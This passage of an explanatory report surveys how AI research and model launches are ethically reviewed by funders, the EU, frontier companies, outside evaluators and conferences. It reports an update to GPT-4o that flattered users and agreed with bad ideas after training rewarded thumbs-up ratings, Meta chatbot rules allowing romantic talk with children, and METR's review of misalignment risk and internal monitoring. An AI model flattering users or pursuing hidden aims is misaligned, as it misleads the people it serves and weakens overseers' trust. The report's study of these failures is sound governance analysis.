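| Involving affected people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panelists found something new in 26 of the 35 proposals but suggested specific remedies in only six. Several researchers wanted more help, and one complained that the comments did not indicate how serious each problem was. The second row of the table suggests that many applicants also confused the new review with the old one.

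In a survey covering 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, including four of the six (67%) who had to reply to the panel. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whose projects had passed without a reply would do so only if required.

Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change that followed the review, and one of them said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Another six expected the review to shape their work later. One researcher said the panel raised its concerns too late because the team had already collected its data, so even a funder's review can come after the methods are fixed.

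All of this is self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, and nobody knows how much they would have changed their plans without it. The four concrete changes are more convincing than the 58%, because an outsider could check them against the original proposals. A funder could get better evidence by choosing at random which low-risk proposals go to the panel, then asking outsiders to compare the projects a year later without knowing which had been reviewed.

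The organisers planned to ask for an ethics update in each project's annual report, which would at least show whether teams had kept their promises. They also expected that, if the scheme grew to hundreds of grants, staff could roughly halve the panel's work by sorting proposals before the academics saw them.

Interest in the scheme has grown faster than the evidence about its effects. The Stanford Daily reports that researchers have asked the panel for advice outside the grant process, and that the scheme has begun to expand into other areas of engineering and technology. Stanford University (2023) says that several major technology companies are using it as a model, but doesn't name them. *Vulnerability in research ethics* urges funders to require ethical reflection from the proposal to the final report, citing Stanford's experience.

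### How the EU reviews its grants

The EU runs a much larger scheme, called the ethics appraisal, to review projects funded by Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. The programme had selected 21,329 proposals for funding by January 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes report on Research and Technological Development Activities in 2025* (2026).

The review starts with a self-assessment. Applicants fill in a table of nine categories, such as human participants, personal data and AI, and say whether anyone could misuse the results. If they answer yes to any question, they must explain how they will deal with the issue. Aparisi Rey is an ethics officer at the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists and their teams. In the slides *How to deal with ethics requirements* (2025), Aparisi Rey advises applicants to tick a box whenever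 they are in doubt and warns them not to leave one blank in the hope that nobody will notice.

In the next step, screening, two independent experts normally read each proposal that is likely to be funded (European Commission, 2022, slides). They can clear the proposal, require the team to appoint an ethics adviser, or send it to a full assessment if it raises serious or complex issues. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) lists profiling people and using deception that may harm them as examples of such issues. The Reddit experiment profiled people and arguably deceived them in a way that could have harmed them.

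At least four experts carry out the full assessment. They can ask for more information or write requirements into the grant agreement, such as a deadline for producing a risk plan. They can declare a project unacceptable only after a second assessment, and this rarely happens.

The appraisal doesn't replace local ethics committees. The law behind Horizon Europe requires researchers to get any necessary approvals before the relevant work starts, which can be long after the grant begins (quoted in Karatzas, 2022). During the project, the Commission can carry out ethics checks and audits, and researchers should report any substantial new issue, according to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026). These later checks partly address WHO's complaint that committees examine AI research too early, though they depend on somebody noticing that the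 project has changed.

The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the standard contract for Horizon Europe grants, also requires recipients to pass their ethics duties on to subcontractors and to partners that receive no EU money. If a recipient breaks the agreement, the Commission can reduce the grant.

### The EU's questions about AI

Horizon Europe's predecessor, Horizon 2020, had no separate category for AI. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) introduced one for any project that develops or uses AI. Applicants who say yes must answer four further questions:

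- Could the system stigmatise people or discriminate against them?
- Does it interact with, replace or influence human decision-making?
- Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended use or plausible alternative uses?
- Does it raise any other ethical issue, for example because it is covert or encourages addiction?

The third question covers much of what the Common Rule leaves out. Applicants who answer yes must justify the need for the technology and explain how they will reduce the harm during the research and once the system is in use. In serious cases they also need an assessment of the system's effects on human rights or of the algorithm's wider impact.

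The guidance says that some AI projects could not be funded at all. Its examples include systems that risk manipulating people, creating attachment or hiding that they are machines. A strict reading would rule out the Reddit experiment and many companion chatbots. It could also rule out safety research in which a team trains a deceptive model to learn how to detect one, so the experts have to consider whether the public will ever encounter the system.

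Fernandez-Ranada explains that a security screening, separate from the ethics review, covers knowledge that could help criminals or terrorists, including with biological weapons. If the team training a model on virology papers applied for an EU grant, security reviewers would therefore assess its most dangerous results. The ethics experts would still consider other misuse, such as surveillance that threatens civil liberties.

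In May 2026 the Commission published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which gives more detailed advice on assessing how a system could interfere with people's legal rights and how to prevent it. Mantelero, the expert who prepared it, observes that traditional EU ethics review doesn't focus specifically on these rights. One example is a companion robot for schools. An ordinary review might ask about parents' consent and the security of recordings, but Mantelero also asks which values the robot would suggest to children, because this could affect their freedom of thought and right to education.

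The method has two main stages. Researchers first plan the assessment and identify the rights at risk, then analyse the risks and decide how to manage them. Mantelero provides a questionnaire for researchers, another for reviewers, and a worked case. However, a notice at the front says that the advice is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations. It also warns that reviewers may judge very similar projects differently, so an applicant can complete the assessment and still not know whether the project will pass.

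### How often the EU steps in

The best figures come from Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers 8,482 proposals selected for funding between 2016 and 2019 under the ERC and two schemes for training researchers. Reviewers attached conditions to 4,936 of them, or 58%.

Applicants identified about 8,000 ethics issues in those 4,936 proposals, and the experts identified about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, where experts found more than three times as many issues as applicants. By the experts' standards, self-assessment alone would have missed a lot. But the totals don't measure how much harm the experts prevented, because a missing data-protection document counts as an issue just as a dangerous experiment does. The most common categories included personal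 data and work outside the EU.

A funder loses much of its leverage if it signs the grant agreement before researchers meet its requirements, because reducing a grant in the middle of a project is harder than delaying it and may leave junior researchers without jobs. In the two training schemes, researchers could meet more than 99% of the requirements after the agreement was signed, compared with 26% for the ERC.

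Horizon Europe has tried to focus ethics review on the riskiest projects. Aparisi Rey reports that ERC staff clear 73% of proposals themselves in about three weeks. Outside experts clear another 21% at screening, which takes seven weeks, and only 6% need the full assessment, which takes three months. A large funder can therefore spare most projects a long review. These figures aren't comparable with the 58%, because the ERC now writes ethics tasks into the contract only in complex or serious cases. Fewer formal conditions may reflect the new rules rather than better proposals.

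### Other funders

Elsewhere, funders often rely on ordinary ethics committees. Canadian federal grants require ethics approval before the money is released, according to *Ethics and integrity*, a comparison of Canadian and Horizon Europe rules by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. American agencies that follow the Common Rule also require committee approval for research on people. These conditions are firm, but like the committees they rely on, they miss projects without human participants.

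Some public funding also goes to companies. Eureka, an international network that supports industrial research, runs Eurostars, a grant programme for innovative small firms. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment that becomes part of the grant agreement. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026) has included information about the EU's AI Act since 2023 and added more on its implementation in June 2025. The programme suggests that small firms can meet such conditions in return for funding.

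In Britain, *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* proposed in 2021 that public funders require a "trustworthy AI statement" from every applicant. Assessors would compare the statement with existing standards, such as a self-assessment checklist written by EU experts. This would be cheaper than a separate panel, but it would work only if the people judging the science also knew enough to judge the ethics. Stanford's experience suggests they often don't, since its panel found new issues in most of the proposals the institute already wanted to fund.

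WHO includes private as well as public funders among the organisations that could share responsibility for overseeing AI research in health, which makes sense because a medical charity can attach the same conditions to its grants as a government. But a researcher who dislikes one funder's conditions can look for another funder. Bernstein and colleagues cite this freedom to answer the charge that their review scheme threatens academic freedom, but it is also the scheme's main weakness. Funders could reduce the problem by agreeing on a common set of questions and telling one another when an applicant withdraws during review.

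### Companies that don't need a grant

A company that trains frontier models with its own money has no funder to satisfy. A government might still have something else the company wants, such as computing power or contracts.

A government that grants time on its supercomputers could require a review first, just as a funder does. This would work for many university projects, but the training run described earlier, for a model with 400 billion parameters, needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would take about 104 days. The operators of a public machine shared by many research groups could rarely set aside that much capacity for one company, and a frontier company would normally use private data centres.

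Small projects could also avoid the condition easily. At the same speed, the virology project needs less than 30 chip-hours, spread over however many chips it takes to hold the model. Anyone could rent that from a commercial cloud for a small sum. Review of public computing would mostly affect academics who want free access, including many whose work is harmless.

Government contracts are more promising because frontier companies do sell to governments. *Data ethics requirements for RM6200 Artificial Intelligence Suppliers*, written for a British public purchasing scheme, lists questions that buyers could ask bidders. The questions cover what problem the product addresses, which algorithms it uses, and whether the supplier built it from scratch or on an existing system. Suppliers would also have to be open about how they built the product.

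These questions come after somebody has trained the model, and a supplier that built its product on another company's model may not know the answers. To influence training, a government would have to announce that it will buy future models only from developers whose plans an outside body reviewed before training began. Developers would then have a reason to accept review if the contracts outweighed the delay. But the government would have to keep to its rule even when the best model on the market came from a developer that had skipped review, and a health service or an army might not want to go without that model.

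Governments can extend their ethics requirements a little further through joint research. A frontier company that joins a Horizon Europe project as an unpaid partner takes on the project's ethics duties, but only for its part in that project.

Within a company, the nearest equivalent to a grant is a decision to give a team staff or chips. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies tie ethics review to decisions about resources, such as how many people a team may hire. For a frontier model, the natural time for review would be when executives commit the chips for a large training run. The review would come as early as a funder's, but the same executives could overrule it.

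## Review inside AI companies

Frontier companies mostly review their own work. They have published long policies on launch review and much less on how they approve research.

### Approving a research project

Microsoft comes closest to the university system. Microsoft Research has its own IRB for studies of people. Product teams follow a separate Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, under which they write an impact assessment early in a project. They report it to a central office if the system could affect someone's legal position or life chances, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. These criteria cover people who never agreed to take part. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted about 300 such cases in 2023, or roughly six a week, so the criteria seem narrow enough for one office to manage the caseload.

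Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, a group of senior staff, checks research projects and outside collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier noted in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that an earlier DeepMind committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The main safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic apply when a model reaches a listed level of ability, or seems likely to. They don't require researchers to submit a plan. The policies would apply if a team at one of these companies wanted to train a model further on virology papers, because of what the model might be able to do, but they would not cover a study that secretly profiled users.

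OpenAI has begun to review models earlier. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access and wrote new tests before restoring access for some staff. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

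That would be the closest frontier research has come to having a protocol. But it would still be a safety review, and a specialist in containing models may not notice that a study deceives people or relies on badly paid crowdworkers, so a company needs ethics reviewers as well as safety specialists.

### How OpenAI approves a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous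 new threat, or could make a threat from start to finish without human help.

A launch goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, such as attacks by human experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. This sets out how severe harm could come about, what protects against it, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
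4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence or recommends stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision.

OpenAI's advisory group can't block a launch. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without waiting for their advice. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until it is satisfied (OpenAI, 2025). But directors can only use these powers if somebody tells them about a problem in time.

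For major launches, OpenAI publishes what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, though it can leave out sensitive details. It brings in outside testers if it thinks a launch warrants them and suitable ones are available. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's advice. This takes little effort and lets hundreds of well-informed people notice if the company ignores a warning.

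In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU rules. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. Recording what could make the reasoning fail is good practice for any reviewer, because it tells whoever checks the model later what to look for. OpenAI (2026) still treats the older framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so one that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law.

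In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the 2025 version clearer than its predecessor but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. This could make one company's careless launch a reason for another's, even though OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

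The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until the company has specified adequate protections. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached that level. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received.

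The pause is decent evidence that the framework can slow the company down. But some work on Astra continued under new security rules, which OpenAI was writing when it already had the model. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a model this capable, but in August 2026 it was still promising a revision.

The framework also leaves out much. Of the five invented projects used earlier to compare triggers, it would clearly cover the large training run, and probably the virology project because of the likely jump in ability. It would not cover the companion chatbot with teenage users, because improving its memory for conversations is not expected to cause harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. OpenAI would need another review for that project.

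### The other three companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works in much the same way. Under the May 2025 version, staff write reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. They must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. Neither the board nor the trust has to approve individual launches. Anthropic publishes summaries of the reports, and promised to have an outsider check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures.

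In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than earlier models because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI says it has treated some of its own models the same way. This rule is sensible, since waiting for proof that a model is dangerous would reward a company for running weak tests. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to give more weight to regular public risk reports, but dropped an earlier pledge to stop training if safeguards fell behind.

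Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The February 2025 version named three internal councils, including the one that reviews research, that might have to approve the company's response. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The company has sometimes released models before reporting on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was available for about three weeks in spring 2025 before Google published its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits.

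At Microsoft, under a framework also from February 2025, staff test a model's abilities before and after adding safeguards. They then recommend a decision to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, who decide. In their recommendation, staff have to argue that the remaining risk is low or medium and that the benefits outweigh it. This is closer to an ethics committee's review than applying a simple threshold would be, but Microsoft, unlike a committee, profits from the benefits being weighed.

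All four companies let their own employees make ordinary launch decisions. The arrangement has some advantages, because staff understand the model and can see confidential results. Its weaknesses are clearest in cases where it failed.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

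OpenAI explained why it released a GPT-4o update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

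The test results were also less independent of the training than they seemed. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI then judged the result partly by users' reactions. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in an A/B test too. Only the expert testers were judging something other than whether users liked the responses.

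OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, add tests for flattery and announce even subtle changes.

Letting a tester's unease stop a launch is the most important of these changes and the easiest to abandon under pressure. A company could guard against this by requiring testers to record their concerns before they see the A/B results, and requiring anyone who overrules them to sign a written explanation.

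The severe-harm framework would not have helped. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, saying it didn't meet the definition of severe harm, and planned to handle it through product rules and monitoring instead. Excluding persuasion is a fair reading of the definition, but a small harm to hundreds of millions of people can also be serious, and ordinary product review has to be good enough to catch it.

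### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

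Meta confirmed that the document was real. Several departments had approved it, including its passages about romance with children. Meta removed those passages within days after Reuters asked about them, and said that they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly how the passages got through review. The reviewers may have read a long document quickly, or each department may have assumed that another had checked the part about children. They may also have approved whatever they thought the company could defend, since the rulebook stated that it didn't necessarily describe ideal answers. Requiring more signatures would not fix any of these problems, but a child-protection specialist from outside the company, with the power to reject the chapter on children, might have stopped the passages.

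Meta's process for reviewing research on its users might not have covered a rulebook. Staff may examine experiments and new models closely but treat the instructions that shape millions of conversations as ordinary policy.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful OpenAI models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an early GPT-4 without the board's approval. Kokotajlo added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

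Microsoft at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's technology. It later told the newspaper that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's directors weren't told either. One director found out when an employee stopped them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

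The harm to users in India was probably small. The more serious problem is that a company could skip the review and still run the test. The board relied on staff to remember the review and had no control over the computers that ran the model. A stronger system would prevent engineers from connecting a new model to a public product until the reviewers had recorded their approval. This would take little work for a model that runs on the company's own servers.

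### How to design a better board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of a company ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They wrote in 2023 without data on which designs reduce risk, so their work is mainly a careful list of options. The table applies the five choices to OpenAI's advisory group, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council that Google set up in 2019, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. The figures for Meta's board are from 2023.

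| Choice | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Google's 2019 council | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Judge dangerous abilities and safeguards | Advise on the ethics of AI | Rule on decisions about posts |
| Legal structure | Part of the company | Outside advisers | Separate company, with money from a trust |
| Members | OpenAI leaders, for one year | Eight people whom Google chose | 22 people, for up to three terms of three years |
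| Decisions | Recommendations | Advice | Binding on individual posts |
| Resources | Company reports, outside experts if it wants them | Four planned meetings a year | About $20 million a year |

Google's AI ethics council lasted about a week. Employees petitioned against one member, think tank president Kay Coles James, a conservative, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council, and Google then dissolved it. Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments can determine whether a board survives, and suggest that a separate committee make them.

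Even with different members, the council could not have reviewed launches. It would have met four times a year, so a model that was ready on a random day would have waited more than six weeks on average for the next meeting. A company that releases models every few weeks would either ignore such a board or ask it only about general principles. A board that reviews launches has to be able to meet at short notice, and shouldn't need the company's permission to do so.

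Meta's Oversight Board has much more independence. Meta funds the trust several years in advance, which makes it harder to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget. The board helps choose its own new members, and a contract makes its decisions binding. But Schuett and colleagues point out that a contract can't physically force Meta to obey, so the worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking it. The board's binding power also covers only content on Meta's platforms, so it didn't give the board a vote on the chatbot rulebook.

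A third company, Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board on policing technology that could only advise. In 2022 Axon announced plans for drones with Tasers in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan, but members can't use that form of pressure again once they have left.

Reviewers who are more independent of a company tend to have less information about it. Staff can hear about a problem in casual conversation, while outsiders rely on documents from management, which may arrive late or have important details buried deep inside. Schuett and colleagues recommend checking several sources against one another. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they think the board will catch mistakes, in which case having a weak board would be worse than having no board.

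For frontier models, a reasonable compromise would be an outside board that could delay a launch for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and publish its reasons. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a permanent veto. A delay would have given someone time to investigate the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. A company racing its competitors would take the threat of a delay seriously, because a month matters a great deal to it. The board would need at least one member who can read the technical evidence and one who knows the people likely to be harmed.

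### Who checks the reviewers

Outsiders can also check a company's review afterwards. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of the company's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

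METR's best guess was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion, but the two disagreed about the reasons. That disagreement is more important because models are quickly becoming more capable, and a safety argument that depends on their limits will stop holding. Material withheld from the public report also led METR to think Anthropic's internal monitoring was weaker than it appeared, so a public summary is no substitute for letting an outsider read the full report. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that its own internal monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools.

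Outside checks depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed the finding and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

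The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has secrets worth protecting, including details that could help someone steal or misuse a model. But employees who don't know what they're allowed to say will tell evaluators less, even if the dismissals were justified. A company can reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what staff may discuss. Someone other than the executives under review should judge any alleged breach. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, though a board inside the company could promise them little protection.

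In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules for conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who work on site should learn far more than those who read a report. But they may also depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access, so it matters whether they can publish a conclusion that the company dislikes.

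An advisory group also can't do much if the company has too few specialists to write the reports it relies on. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denied.

The US government has started to press for outside checks too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Microsoft, signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. In December they agreed that by the end of the year they would form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each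 board review compliance by then.

The commitments are voluntary, and as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, nothing specifies when the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. In financial auditing, companies also choose and pay their auditors, but the law and professional standards determine what an auditor has to examine. AI auditing has no comparable standards yet, so a company can look for a lenient auditor.

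The announced controls focus on whether models access computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor who checked only that would have missed both the flattering update and the chatbot rulebook. It would be more useful for the auditor to get a list of every model, major update and behaviour policy that reached the public in the past year, and look for the approval behind each one. They could then read a random sample of the approvals in full, including any objections that managers overruled. Looking for the approvals would have exposed the test in India, and reading them would have revealed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

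## Review by conferences before publication

Researchers who want to publish in a leading AI venue must satisfy reviewers from outside their own company or university. In machine learning, these venues are mostly conferences, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three now ask reviewers to look for ethical problems as well as technical ones.

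### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2018, Brent Hecht and other members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group of early-career computer scientists, proposed that peer review should make researchers confront the harm their work might do. They argued that conferences share responsibility for the research they promote because they give it attention and legitimacy.

NeurIPS adopted a similar idea in 2020, when it required every submission to include a broader-impact statement describing the work's possible good and bad effects on society. Reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but NeurIPS would not reject a paper for its statement alone, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021).

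Reviewers could also attach an ethics flag, a formal mark that a paper raises an ethical concern. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews, thirteen in all, went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, such as removing a problematic dataset. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a blog post that quotes the organisers' account, objected that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. It also said that rejecting work for breaking professional ethics can be hard to distinguish from rejecting it because reviewers dislike its questions or results.

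After one year, in 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist and published ethics guidelines with questions for authors, such as whether their data contained personally identifiable information (NeurIPS, 2021). *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) quotes the organisers as saying that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. NeurIPS also recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, even if the science was weak, because the organisers wanted to educate authors more than to police them.

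### What authors write

Early studies of the statements, summarised in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), found that researchers often skipped a required statement or wrote very little, and that many discussed benefits while avoiding harms. Theorists struggled to predict distant consequences, and many computer scientists had little training in thinking about them.

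More recent statements in AI music research are similar. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared two music conferences with different rules. The first, ISMIR, offers authors an optional extra page. In 2024, 37 of its 133 papers included an ethics statement, averaging 169 words. Six of these statements reported only that an ethics committee had approved the project, and two more didn't discuss any harm. The other 29, from 22% of all the papers, did discuss harm.

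The second conference, NIME, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 AI papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. But many were a single paragraph that closely followed the instructions, which mainly cover funding, conflicts of interest and consent. Requiring a statement seems to get nearly all authors to write something, and they then answer whatever they were asked. Organisers who want authors to discuss misuse should ask about it directly.

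Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent music papers, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Twelve had no statement, including one about a system trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs. Only two papers discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at ISMIR. The team suspects companies are wary of even acknowledging the risk. That is plausible, although the sample is small and the team chose nine of the papers itself.

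### The rules in 2026

| | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must provide | A checklist, with no separate impact section | An impact statement | Agreement to follow the Code of Ethics |
| What is optional | A discussion of harms anywhere in the paper | More than the stock sentences | An ethics statement of up to one page |
| Are rejected papers public? | If the authors agree | If the authors agree | Yes |

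ICML has the strictest formal rule because its statement is compulsory. However, it supplies two stock sentences that authors may copy to state that their work could have many consequences but none that need highlighting. This saves time for someone proving a theorem, but readers can't tell whether authors who copy the sentences considered the work's consequences. ICLR tells authors they needn't write anything if they see no ethical issue.

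ICML's *Research Ethics* also says that authors need not deal comprehensively with speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. This exception is reasonable for a slightly faster training algorithm but fits frontier models badly, because they are general-purpose by design and their developers could call many of the worst uses speculative.

At NeurIPS, a reviewer who suspects a major ethical problem picks from eight categories, such as privacy, deception or environmental impact. The reviewer is not supposed to lower the paper's score while waiting for experts to assess it. If the problem is already clear, no expert needs to see it, and the reviewer reports it to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal.

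Ethics reviewers then say whether the concern is valid, whether the other reviewers missed anything, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. The authors can reply. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML can't reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can in extreme cases. The work is rushed. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers, with a main review period of two weeks.

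In 2023, ICLR had five chairs go through 190 flagged papers and decide which ones to send to its ethics committee. If authors had no right to use their data, the paper went to senior organisers and the conference's legal team instead.

Ethical concerns can also affect the decision on a paper that has not been flagged. ICML and NeurIPS reserve their top two review scores for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations. A borderline paper could therefore be rejected partly on ethical grounds without appearing in any count of ethical rejections.

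### How often a flag matters

Conferences rarely reject papers on ethical grounds. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions for ethics review. NeurIPS accepted eight conditionally, and all eight eventually appeared. It rejected one because the authors couldn't realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due. A separate track for datasets rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

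The dataset track had more serious cases the next year. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 81 of the track's papers and ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31. In four papers, the problems were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, but the track's chairs made the final decisions. In 2021, the organisers of NAACL, a language-processing conference, conditionally accepted seven papers, mostly asking for clarification about research on people and ethics committee approval (NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*).

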